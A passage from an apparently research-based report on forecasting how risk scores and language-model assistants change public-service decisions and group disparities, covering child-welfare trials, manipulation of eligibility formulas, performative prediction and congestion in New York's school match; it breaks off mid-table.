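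Mandatory risk assessment in Kentucky bail decisions also had less effect than it would have had if judges had always followed the recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but that increase did not happen.

### Child protection hotlines

Child protection agencies in the United States receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. Workers decide within minutes whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending an investigator to the family. Several counties now give them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. The score is based mainly on the family's past contact with public services. The best-studied tools do not use the allegation in the new report,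 which workers can read themselves.

#### Allegheny County

Allegheny County introduced such a tool at its hotline in August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines the tool's first two years. If the county had let the tool decide alone, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers using the tool to make the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they weighed everything in the report and allowed for the tool's limitations. They were also not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

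*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the tool narrowed the county's racial gaps, based on a comparison of reports from before and after the launch, using data from 2010 to 2020. Before the launch, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this difference by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, nearly half of the original gap. The researchers could check the result for removals against reports of abuse that state law requires the county to investigate regardless of the score.

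The two studies are consistent because they use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with workers who don't have it. The samples differ, so one study's figures can't be directly subtracted from the other's. But a forecaster who assumed that workers would always follow the tool would have predicted that the racial gap would nearly double, from 11 points to 20, but it narrowed.

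A tool with a wide racial gap of its own can still narrow the gap in workers' decisions if it corrects an inconsistency in how they treat similar cases. Before the launch, workers were 6 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child than a white child with the same score. For the highest scores, the new system recommended an investigation by default, and a supervisor had to override it to close the case. This default left less room for treating similar families differently, and the gap narrowed mainly because of these cases. In other cases, workers could still depart from scores they thought were too high.

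Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that errors fell for both Black and white children. This evidence is weaker because they judge errors by whether the county later removed the child from home, and the county's own staff play a large part in removals. Rittenhouse's coauthor Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool.

The effect of a default can change when the agency changes the model. After Allegheny County introduced a newer version of its model, workers screened in substantially more of the children whom the new version flagged as high-risk, according to an evaluation published by the county (Allegheny County, 2023). In reports where workers had discretion, the share of investigated children whom the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. Other policy changes may account for part of that fall.

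#### The Colorado trial

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial run in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about six workers could see the score for a randomly chosen half of the households, and there was no default decision for them to override. They recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

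Hospital records provided an outcome that the agency did not control. Children from households in the group with scores had 29 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, 0.15 per child instead of 0.21, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 51 per cent. The hospital analysis covers the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year. Grimon and Mills chose this subsample after registering their plan, but the main results also hold for the full sample.

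With the score, differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and family income fell by about half. Workers also investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, which they had not done without the score. The racial results are tentative because only about 170 of the children (3.6 per cent) were recorded as Black.

Workers using the score made better choices about which children to investigate among those with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their meeting notes indicate that, with the family's history already summarized in the score, they paid more attention to the new allegation, who had custody and the other children in the report. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have produced wider differences in investigation rates for Hispanic and low-income children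 than workers did with its help. On harm, workers did at least as well as a best-case version of the algorithm, but that comparison is imprecise.

A forecaster using the formula could have predicted the future allocation perfectly for every score and still missed the fall in injuries, because the allocation by score hardly changed. Workers chose different children within each profile, and this changed the outcome rates, which the formula takes from old records.

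The same thing could happen in the employment office. Suppose the course lowers the risk by 30 points for half of the high-risk people and does nothing for the rest, for the recorded average of 15. If the score leaves caseworkers more time to find out who would benefit, they could give all 400 places to the people it helps. The allocation would match the new rule exactly, with 240 places for high-risk women and 160 for high-risk men. Long-term unemployment would fall to 40.8 per cent for women and 37.2 per cent for men, and the gap would be 3.6 points instead of 4.8.

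#### Northampton and two smaller effects

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) tested a risk score in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors saw the score alongside the usual case records when they decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at the highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Baron said in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that the score was a nudge to pay attention to a family and did not prescribe any action.

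Fewer reports could mean less maltreatment, but some of the drop may come from foster care placements, which remove children from the home that prompted the first report.

Elsewhere, workers have used similar scores much less. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams saw a score for some of these reports. Workers noticed very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained it away as relying on old history or lacking context. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. The meetings took place soon after the tool was introduced, so workers may have relied on it more once they knew it better.

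In another large county in the western United States, a technical fault let workers see scores in morning meetings but not in the afternoon. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions made with and without scores, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. When workers could see the score, they screened in fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the investigated families to a less intrusive track. The effects were small, did not extend to higher-risk reports, and faded with time.

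### Could anyone have forecast these results?

Much of the variation has an explanation in hindsight.

| Place | What officials saw | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, nonviolent offences | A recommendation for low scores only | More incarceration of young people, none overall |
| Virginia, rape | Permission for longer sentences at high scores | Shorter sentences |
| Allegheny | A score, with a default for the highest | Smaller racial gaps |
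| Colorado trial | A score, with no recommended action | Better choices among similar cases |
| Northampton | A score, as a prompt to look closer | More action at the highest risk |
| Western county | A score, in morning meetings only | Slightly less intervention at low risk |

A careful forecaster could have predicted some of these results. Virginia's old sentencing records would have shown how leniently judges treated young people, which was a good reason to expect overrides for them. Even applying the 44 per cent figure, which overstates the score's influence, would have reduced the forecast increase for under-23s from 15 points to 6.6, much nearer to the actual 4. In Allegheny, the old records showed the 6-point racial difference at equal scores. A forecaster who knew about the planned default could have predicted that it would reduce that difference, though probably not by how much.

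A forecaster could have predicted the shorter sentences for rape only by knowing that judges wanted to be more lenient and lacked an excuse. Stevenson and Doleac consider such outcomes hard to predict with simulations. A forecaster would not have found the Colorado result in the agency's data either, because the score affected how workers read the rest of the file.

An AI system's effect on disparities depends as much on how officials made decisions before the launch as on their attitude to the tool. A biased score can reduce a disparity if it replaces more biased human decisions. If officials had been compensating for a group's disadvantage, even an accurate score can increase the disparity. The forecaster therefore needs to know how officials treated people in each group who would have received the same score. The agency can calculate this by running the model on its old cases, as Rittenhouse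 and colleagues did.

The effect of a correct prediction also depends on whether officials can do anything useful with it. Wisconsin's public schools use an early warning system to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues found that its predictions were accurate but had little detectable effect on graduation. A warning can help a pupil only if a teacher reads it, does something that would not have happened otherwise, and has effective help to offer. If any of these conditions fails, then in the formula either the allocation stays the same or the outcome rates with and without help are nearly equal, and better predictions would not solve either problem.

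Finally, q can change over time. Judges in Virginia appeared to use the score less over the years, and the effects in the western county were concentrated in the first months. An agency that measures compliance in a short pilot may overestimate it for later years. It can also underestimate later compliance if managers begin to question staff about every override after the pilot. A projection should include explicit assumptions about defaults, training and the consequences of disagreeing with the score, since the agency controls all of these and can change them after launch.

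### Assistants that write instead of scoring

Agencies can also give caseworkers a language model, a system that generates text, to summarise files or draft letters and assessments. The model may not score cases or recommend decisions. The forecaster then has no recommended allocation R to put in the equation, and full compliance has no meaning.

The assistant can still change who gets what. A caseworker with twenty minutes for a case may read a one-page summary instead of a 60-page file, so anything the summary leaves out is unlikely to influence the decision. Suppose the imaginary office has no risk score, but its new summaries tend to omit the part-time jobs that many women have held. Caseworkers come to see these women as less likely to benefit from training, and 40 of the women's 200 places go to men, spread evenly over both risk profiles. Women's long-term unemployment rises to 46.2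 per cent and men's falls to 39.8, so the gap grows from 5.6 points to 6.4. Full compliance with the scoring rule would have narrowed the gap by the same 0.8 points. The office's records would contain no recommendation that caseworkers had followed or overridden.

The trials described above tested scores, and their results do not carry over to summaries. But they make it plausible that an aid can alter decisions without recommending any. In Colorado, a single number changed what workers discussed. A summary can influence discussion in more ways, through its choice of facts, their order and its wording. The Colorado evidence does not show which groups would gain.

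Officials may also find an assistant harder to correct than a scoring tool. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reviews studies in which child welfare workers knew the limits of their scoring tools. Some overrode scores they considered wrong, and others manipulated the information entered into the tool to get a different score. A worker can disagree with a score of 18 because she can see it and compare it with the case. But if an assistant's summary omits a grandmother who looks after the children every afternoon, the worker may never learn that something is missing.

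An agency can test part of this before launch. It can take old files, change only the client's sex or nationality, and compare the assistant's summaries. It can also have staff mark which facts mattered to the original decision and count how often the assistant omits them for each group. But these checks only measure the text, and a difference in wording may not affect decisions. To estimate P_post, the agency has to run a trial that compares decisions on similar cases by caseworkers with and without the assistant.

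The forecaster should define the new situation as one in which a particular assistant is available under particular working conditions. If managers respond to the time saved by doubling each caseworker's caseload, staff will have less time to check the summaries against the files, and the results of the trial may no longer apply. The results may also no longer apply if the supplier replaces the underlying model.

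Assistants that write case notes also make forecasting harder, because their notes become the agency's records. Suppose caseworkers mentioned childcare in the old notes only when they thought it important, while the assistant mentions it whenever a client does. The same client could then have a different profile after the launch even if nothing in her life had changed, and the forecaster would be applying outcome rates from the old notes to people described in the new ones.

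## How the people assessed respond

The people whom officials assess also react to the system, so a forecast can be wrong even if it predicts the officials' behaviour correctly. Jobseekers may change what they tell the employment office, turn down a course, never register, or lose heart when they learn that a model has rated them high-risk. The formula for a future outcome gap has no separate term for these reactions, so each one causes an error in one of the formula's three numbers.

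| Response | Example | What goes wrong in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the system measures | A jobseeker leaves a recent job off her form | The profile shares change, and so do the outcome rates within each profile |
| Not taking up an offer | She declines the course | Fewer people get training than the future allocation assumes |
| Not applying | She never registers | The profile shares change, and she disappears from the records |
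| Reacting to the label | She stops applying for jobs after a high-risk rating | The outcome rates change, with or without the course |

### Changing what the system measures

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households about their homes, schooling and utilities, and a formula turned the answers into a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. Municipal officials learned the formula some time after July 1997, and a sharp drop in the number of families then appeared just above 47. Scores calculated from ordinary household surveys, where no benefit was at stake, showed no such drop.

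Local politicians seem to have caused much of this. Camacho and Conover identified places where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month, and found that 97 per cent of these families scored below 47. The break was also larger where elections for mayor were closer. Some applicants may have cheated too, since there were stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. A forecast based on scores from before 1997 would have missed all of this manipulation.

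People in Indonesia changed what they reported owning, but they apparently didn't change what they bought. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to a census that it used to select households for anti-poverty programmes. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, in *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, found that households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey six months later. Björkegren and colleagues put the under-reporting at 16 per cent. The under-reporting later faded, and neither television sales nor SIM card ownership changed.

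False reports and real changes affect a projection differently. A jobseeker who takes a short job to improve her score may also improve her prospects, so the past outcome rate for people with her new profile could still be roughly right. If she falsely reports a job instead, her prospects stay the same, and that rate may be wrong for her.

The imaginary office with 2,000 jobseekers shows how badly this can mislead a forecaster. Suppose that 200 low-risk men learn which answers lead to a high-risk label and give those answers. The office now labels 600 women and 600 men high-risk, and splits its 400 places equally between the sexes. Long-term unemployment is 45.0 per cent for women and 39.7 per cent for men, so the gap is 5.3 percentage points instead of the forecast 4.8. A forecaster who noticed the new profile shares but kept the old outcome rates would calculate 45.0 per cent for both sexes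 and forecast no gap.

#### The Kenyan experiment

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether a decision rule can be designed to allow for people's attempts to manipulate it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use similar data to decide who gets a loan.

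In some weeks, the researchers recorded normal behaviour. In others, they offered people randomly chosen payments for changing one habit, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. This showed how hard each habit was to change. People could send more texts much more easily than they could receive more calls. Finally, the app offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's.

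The researchers assume the difficulty of changing a habit rises with the square of the change. Under this assumption, a person changes each habit by the weight the rule gives it, divided by a score for how hard the habit is to change. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and texts had a difficulty score of 0.035, so a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, but calls had a difficulty score of 0.48, so she would make only about one more a week.

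The rule could still tell people apart if everyone changed a habit by the same amount. It gets worse at this when some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy to change as someone at the 10th, and people who reported advanced technical skills found it 9 per cent easier than others. Forecasters who project gains and losses across groups therefore need to know whether this ability differs between them, as it might if one group has more help with forms.

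The robust rule's weights are set to minimise the error expected after people have responded. When participants could see exactly how the rules worked, its typical error across all the targets was $4.13, compared with $4.64 for the standard rule. The standard rule's error was 23 per cent higher when it was revealed than when it was hidden. The revealed robust rule's error was only 9.3 per cent higher than that of the hidden standard rule. The robust rule's advantage was not statistically significant for the income target alone.

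These results weaken the case for secrecy, since an agency could publish its rule and lose less accuracy than it might fear. But participants were competing for a few dollars a week and had no benefits at stake. The method also optimizes accuracy across the whole population, so an agency would still have to calculate separately how the robust rule affects the gap between groups.

### Offers that people do not take up

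The forecast for the imaginary office assumes that all 240 high-risk women and 160 high-risk men who are offered the course attend it. If 30 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men decline, perhaps because the course clashes with school hours, and their places stay empty, only 168 women and 144 men are trained.

| | Women's long-term unemployment | Men's long-term unemployment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
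| Today | 45.8% | 40.2% | 5.6 points |
| New rule, everyone accepts | 44.4% | 39.6% | 4.8 points |
| New rule, some decline | 45.5% | 39.8% | 5.6 points |
| New rule, some decline and the office refills their places | 44.8% | 39.2% | 5.5 points |

The forecast narrowing of the gap between men and women disappears, although both still do slightly better than today. If the office offers the empty places to other high-risk people, who decline at the same rates, it still trains 400 people and long-term unemployment falls for both sexes. But this barely narrows the gap, because men get a larger share of the places than forecast. When 10 per cent of men decline and the office leaves the places empty, the new rule narrows the gap only if fewer than about 29 per cent of women decline.

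This example assumes that people who decline would have gained as much from the course as those who accept. If the women who decline have already found work, as thousands of people in the Swiss records had before a programme could start, they lose little by missing the course.

The forecaster also has to know what "trained" means in the records. If the office counted everyone offered training as trained, the old outcome rate already includes people who declined, and only a change in the refusal rate would distort the forecast. If it counted only those who attended, she has to multiply the number of planned offers in each group by the share expected to attend. Applying the attendees' outcome rate to all planned offers makes the system look better than it is.

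### People who never apply

An agency can count the offers that people decline, but it has no record of people who never apply, and their absence can make its published results look better. Suppose that 60 high-risk women in the imaginary office hear that a computer now scores everyone and decide not to register. The office divides its 400 places among the remaining 940 high-risk people, and the gap in its own figures falls to 4.1 points, below the forecast. But about 36 of the 60 missing women are still out of work a year later. When all 1,000 women are counted, the gap is 5.1 points.

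An agency may deliberately make applying difficult, for example by requiring a long form or a visit in person, in the hope that only people who really need help will bother. Economists call this self-targeting. Björkegren and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own problem, because willingness to make an effort can be a useful signal. It works only if the people in greatest need find the effort worthwhile. A woman who looks after a disabled parent may need the course more than anyone and have the least time to apply. Stricter screening would then remove her from the records, and the recorded gap could narrow even as the gap in the population widened.

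The Colombian census reduced this problem by sending interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, while people in richer ones had to ask for an interview. The set of people in the records still wasn't stable. In the years before officials learned the formula, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and Camacho and Conover found that the number of interviews rose around local elections, so the election calendar influenced who entered the data and when. An agency can look for such changes by comparing the people in its records with a survey of the whole population.

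### When the prediction changes the outcome

A performative effect is a change in the world caused by making or using predictions about it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A video service that predicts someone will like a film shows it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

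At an employment office, much of this effect comes from decisions, since a high score may get someone a place on a course. The projection already accounts for those decisions in the future allocation. A label can also affect people who receive the same decision, by changing how they see themselves or how employers and teachers treat them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites the Pygmalion effect, a 1968 finding that high expectations can improve performance, including in education. In a real system the effect may be close to zero, as with the dropout warnings in Wisconsin's schools.

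Even a small effect could matter in the imaginary office. If the high-risk label adds 3 points to each recipient's risk, long-term unemployment rises to 46.2 per cent for women and 40.8 per cent for men. Both figures are worse than today's, although the forecast showed both improving. The gap is 5.4 points, because more women than men receive the label.

#### Accurate predictions that cause harm

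Suppose one jobseeker's risk is 54 per cent plus a tenth of whatever risk the office tells her. If the office tells her 60 per cent, her risk is 60 per cent, so the prediction is right, but 6 of those 60 points come from the prediction itself. If the office told her 20 per cent, her risk would be 56 per cent.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that if an outcome changes smoothly with the published prediction, there must be a prediction that comes true after it is published. Work on performative prediction extends this idea to models that make predictions about many people at once. It pairs each model with the mix of people and outcomes that its use would produce. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data it helps to produce. An agency that keeps retraining its model may settle on a stable one, and will then see no reason in its data to change it. Hardt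 and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because a different model might still make smaller errors if the agency used it instead.

A model's predictions can be accurate through learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or through steering, which means moving the world towards the predictions. High accuracy after launch could come from either, so it does not show that the labels did no harm.

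#### How large the forecasting error can be

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate what happens if a forecaster ignores this effect. She trains a model on records from the time when an old system made the predictions, then uses it to forecast outcomes under a new one. In their simplest case, a person's outcome is a part that depends on her features plus α times the prediction about her, where α is the strength of the performative effect. The forecaster's additional error then lies between two limits:

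(μ/2) × α² × d² ≤ additional error ≤ (γ/2) × α² × d²

Here d² is the average squared difference between the old and new predictions, and μ and γ describe how steeply the chosen measure of error rises. For ordinary squared error both equal 2, so the additional error is exactly α² × d². The result assumes that the old and new predictions are fixed functions of the features and that the forecaster's model is flexible enough to fit the old data correctly.

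In the example above, the strength of the effect, α, is 0.1. If the old system gave the jobseeker a prediction of 60 per cent and the new one gives her 80, her risk rises from 60 to 62 per cent and the forecast is 2 points too low. The squared error is 0.1² × 0.2², or 0.0004. Doubling either α or the difference between the predictions would double the error in points and quadruple the squared error. If the new system raised every woman's prediction by 20 points and left the men's unchanged, the forecast gap would be 2 points too small, which is more than twice the 0.8-point improvement the imaginary office hopes for.

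### Separating the prediction from the person

An agency that has already used a model will usually find it hard to estimate α from its records. Most models are fixed functions of the recorded features, so two people with the same record always received the same prediction. Nobody can see what would have happened to either of them with a different prediction.

Suppose an old model added 20 points of predicted risk for every earlier spell of unemployment, and actual risk rose by 22 points per spell in the records. One explanation is that each spell adds 20 points to actual risk and the prediction adds a tenth of its own value, which is 2 more points per spell. Another is that each spell adds 22 points and the prediction has no effect. Both fit the records perfectly. But if a new model adds only 10 points of predicted risk per spell, someone with three earlier spells would have an actual risk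 of 63 per cent under the first explanation and 66 per cent under the second.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect is not identified in this situation without further assumptions. They then give three conditions that can make it identified:

- **Randomised predictions.** If the old system added random noise to its predictions, similar people received different ones, and the agency can compare their outcomes. This works only for predictions that the old system had some chance of giving to that kind of person.
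- **Discrete predictions.** If the old system only labelled people high-risk or low-risk, those just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike except for the label. A jump in outcomes at the cutoff then measures the label's effect, provided that everything else changes smoothly there.
- **Over-parameterised models.** A model is over-parameterised in this sense if it is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. If risk really rises in a straight line with age, but the old predictions followed a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions.

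Randomisation needs the fewest assumptions, but it means giving some people a prediction that the agency knows to be less accurate. Comparing people just above and just below a cutoff, as in the Virginia sentencing study, avoids this. But to apply the result to people far from the cutoff, the agency must assume that the label adds the same amount to everyone's outcome. The comparison also fails if people can choose their side of the cutoff. Camacho and Conover warn researchers against using the Colombian scores this way for that reason.

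Over-parameterisation is the hardest condition for an agency to defend. The agency has to know that the real relationship is simpler than its model, and the proof also requires the effects of features and predictions to add together. If the real relationship with age is curved, the agency will wrongly attribute that curve to the predictions.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the theory on American census data with simulated performative effects. When the old predictions came from a fixed linear model, including them as an input made forecasts under a new model worse than leaving them out. When any of the three conditions held, including them removed the additional error. With plenty of data, a little random noise was enough. The simulation confirms the mathematics but does not measure how strongly a real high-risk label affects jobseekers.

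The method also assumes that the mix of people stays the same and that one person's prediction does not affect anyone else, so it does not cover false answers or people who stop applying. The Kenyan method covers changes in behaviour but treats the characteristic it predicts as fixed. An office that expects both behaviour and the characteristic to change cannot rely on either method alone.

An agency with no earlier model has no records from which to estimate the effect of its predictions. If it leaves the effect out of the projection, it assumes that α is zero. It should state this assumption and calculate how large α would have to be to reverse the forecast.

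An agency that used a model but did not store the predictions is only slightly better off. It may be able to recreate them if it kept the exact model and the original inputs. But it cannot recreate predictions that included random noise, so it loses the most useful variation and must rely on a cutoff or on the model's complexity. It also needs to know who saw each prediction, because a score that only the caseworker saw cannot have discouraged the jobseeker directly.

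### What earlier policy changes can reveal

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in historical data can change when policy changes, because people had adapted their behaviour to the old policy. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to every outcome rate and refusal rate in a projection, since those rates reflect how jobseekers behaved under the rules of the time.

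Earlier changes can still help if they altered the same thing the new system will. If the office doubled the number of course places two years ago, its records may show how many women and men declined the additional offers. If it once made registration more demanding, it can see which groups then registered less often. The Indonesian experiment gives some idea of how people respond when a new question might affect their benefits. These estimates can fail if the new offer is different in kind. A refusal rate of 30 per cent for a caseworker's suggestion may not hold when someone who refuses could lose her benefit.

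Other responses arise only with the new system, so earlier changes in course places can't show how people will react when they learn the model's formula, or read in a letter that a computer has rated them high-risk. Where the response is a change in behaviour, Björkegren and colleagues offer a way to predict it, and describe their work as a machine-learning interpretation of Lucas's argument. They measure how hard each habit is to change, which should stay the same under different rules, and use these measurements to predict the response to a rule that nobody has tried.

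The researchers predicted that the robust rules would have a typical error of $4.02 once people knew how the rules worked, and the actual figure was $4.13. For the standard rules, they predicted $7.78, and the actual figure was $4.64. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) reports that the method ranked rules well but sometimes overestimated how much people would manipulate them. An agency could use such a method to choose between designs, but with less confidence in its estimates of how large the effects would be.

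Asking people how others would respond is cheaper but less reliable. The researchers asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how Kenyans would react to the payments. The costs implied by their answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs, and respondents generally underestimated how hard habits were to change.

The timing of a response is also hard to infer from the past. In Colombia, the break at the cutoff appeared about three years after the interviews began, once officials knew the formula. In Indonesia, the under-reporting was present after six months and then faded. A forecaster who relied on the first year of data would have missed the Colombian response and expected the Indonesian one to last.

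## Scarce places, spillovers and feedback

Suppose an education office writes to 400 pupils and tells each one that they are almost certain to get into a popular school if they apply. Each letter would be right if nobody else received one, but the school has only 50 free seats. If 20 per cent of the pupils act on the letter, 80 apply and the acceptance rate falls to 62.5 per cent.

The formula for a future outcome gap can go wrong in the same way. It adds up forecasts for separate profiles, so it assumes that a decision about one person does not change the result for another. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference. Congestion occurs when people who receive the same help reduce its benefit to each other, as the 80 applicants do. Displacement occurs when people who receive help take places or jobs from people who do not. Either can violate the stable-effects condition,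 and a small pilot may reveal neither. For example, if the office had sent only 40 letters, about 8 pupils would have applied and all would have got in.

### Congestion in New York's high school match

In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with New York City's public school system. Pupils there can rank as many of about 900 high school programmes as they like, and a central algorithm gives each pupil one place. As they apply, an online tool rates their chance of admission to most programmes as high (at least 99 per cent), medium or low (under 1 per cent).

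The aim was to get more pupils into high-performing high schools from 240 middle schools that seldom send pupils there. These middle schools supplied a third of the city's new high school pupils, but only 11.5 per cent of those at high-performing schools. Yet more than half of their pupils had a high chance of getting into at least one suitable programme within 45 minutes of home.

The researchers simulated what would happen if every pupil were told about every such programme. The simulation covered 56 programmes and used the applications from 2024–25. It assumed that a fixed share of the pupils who received recommendations would pick one at random and put it at the top of their list. The pupils who competed for a recommended place had all started with a "high" chance of getting it. When 20 per cent of recipients followed a recommendation in this way, only 70 per cent of those competing for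 a recommended place got it. When 50 per cent did, 45 per cent got it.

The policy was meant to reduce inequality, but pupils with the fewest options would have fared worst. At 20 per cent, those with only one suitable programme had an acceptance rate of 51.6 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent for those with five or more. Where good programmes are rare, the recommendations send everyone in the area to the same one. Bronx Latin was the only eligible school in the Bronx, and 1,304 pupils had no other suitable programme.

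Giving every pupil at a middle school the same list, as earlier projects had done, would have been worse still. With these shared lists, 41 of the 56 programmes in the simulation turned away more than half of the applicants who had followed a recommendation, compared with 5 when the lists accounted for each pupil's chances.

#### Capping the recommendations

Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by limiting how many pupils could receive a recommendation for each programme. They started with generous caps, simulated the pupils' responses, and ran the match. If a programme's acceptance rate for pupils with a "high" chance fell below a target, they lowered its cap. They repeated the process until every programme met the target.

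They also spread the recommendations across pupils by valuing each pupil's list at the square root of its length. Two recommendations count as 1.41 if they go to the same pupil and 2 if they go to different pupils. This favours pupils who would otherwise get none. The table gives the results when 20 per cent of pupils follow a recommendation and the target acceptance rate is 80 per cent.

| Method | Recommendations | Pupils who receive any | Acceptance rate | Pupils placed in a recommended programme |
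|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every suitable programme | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Capped | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Capped and spread | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The last method sends 10,000 fewer recommendations than the first and places 147 more pupils. It raises the acceptance rate for pupils with one suitable programme to 76.2 per cent, still far below the 95.8 per cent for those with five or more. When half of the pupils follow a recommendation, slightly fewer get places with capping and spreading than with no caps (2,515 against 2,589), but far fewer are rejected.

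The caps protect only pupils with a "high" chance. Among those with a medium chance, the average acceptance rate at these programmes fell from 63.8 to 49.0 per cent in the simulation. Of the pupils who lost a place, 75.7 per cent were eligible for free or cheaper school lunches, compared with 86.1 per cent of those who gained one. So the policy would shift places towards poorer pupils, but most of those who lost places would be poor too. A projection covering only the pupils who receive recommendations would leave out the pupils who lose places.

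#### The randomised trial

The city tried the method in autumn 2025 with 15 programmes, none of them in the Bronx. The caps were stricter than in the simulation, and were set to keep the acceptance rate at 95 per cent even if 40 per cent of pupils followed a recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned middle schools to have none, half or all of their eligible pupils in the treatment group. The parents of the 444 pupils in the treatment group received emails listing the recommended programmes, while the parents of the 822 control pupils did not. The researchers reran the allocation with the two groups swapped to find out which programmes the control pupils would have seen.

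| | Emails (444 pupils) | No emails (822 pupils) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked a recommended programme | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Got a place in one | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |
| Got a place in any of the 15 programmes | 8.3% | 6.3% | 0.344 |

The emails very probably changed where pupils applied, but the evidence that they changed where pupils ended up is weaker. Of the 444 pupils, 25 got a recommended place, compared with about 15 at the control group's rate, so the result depends on about ten pupils. Without an adjustment for borough and school size, the p-value for this difference rises to 0.104, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time if the emails had no effect.

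All 25 pupils in the email group who competed for a recommended place got one, as did 27 of the 28 such pupils in the control group. The email group's result hardly tests the caps, because a group this small could not have crowded many programmes. The claim that caps prevent congestion at scale still depends on the simulation.

The trial may also understate the effect of the emails. At schools where half of the eligible pupils were assigned to get them, the other half were about 8 percentage points more likely to rank an option they would have been recommended than pupils at schools where no one got emails. Friends may have passed on the advice, or the schools may have differed to begin with. The estimate is uncertain because few pupils were in this position.

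### Why a school match is easier to forecast

New York's algorithm follows a published procedure called deferred acceptance. Each pupil applies to the first programme on their list. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. A programme can later drop an applicant it has kept for one it ranks higher, and the process ends when no rejected pupil has a programme left on their list.

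The researchers had the pupils' lists, the number of seats, the ranking criteria and the lottery numbers that break ties, so they could change some lists, rerun the match, and see who gained and who lost. They mainly had to guess how pupils would respond. They left out programmes that use auditions or essays, because nobody knows how such a programme would have ranked a pupil who never applied. They were forecasting places, which the algorithm itself assigns. Rerunning the match cannot show whether a pupil does better at the new school, which is harder to forecast.

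Rerunning the match also gives an upper limit on what advice could achieve. If every eligible pupil followed a recommendation, the 15 programmes could take 873 of the 4,982 eligible pupils while keeping the 95 per cent acceptance rate. In 2024–25, 42 actually got such places. Placing more than 873 of them would require more seats or taking places from other pupils with a "high" chance.

### Ranking people when places run short

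Many agencies use simpler rules to allocate places. Moon and Guha (2026) compare two of them in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Under strict ranking, the agency serves the highest category first and moves down until no places are left. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed proportion of the places.

The imaginary employment office has 600 high-risk women and 400 high-risk men. The table compares strict ranking with a rule that reserves 70 per cent of the training places for high-risk people and 30 per cent for low-risk people.

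| Places | Strict ranking: women and men trained | Ratio | Weighted shares: women and men trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
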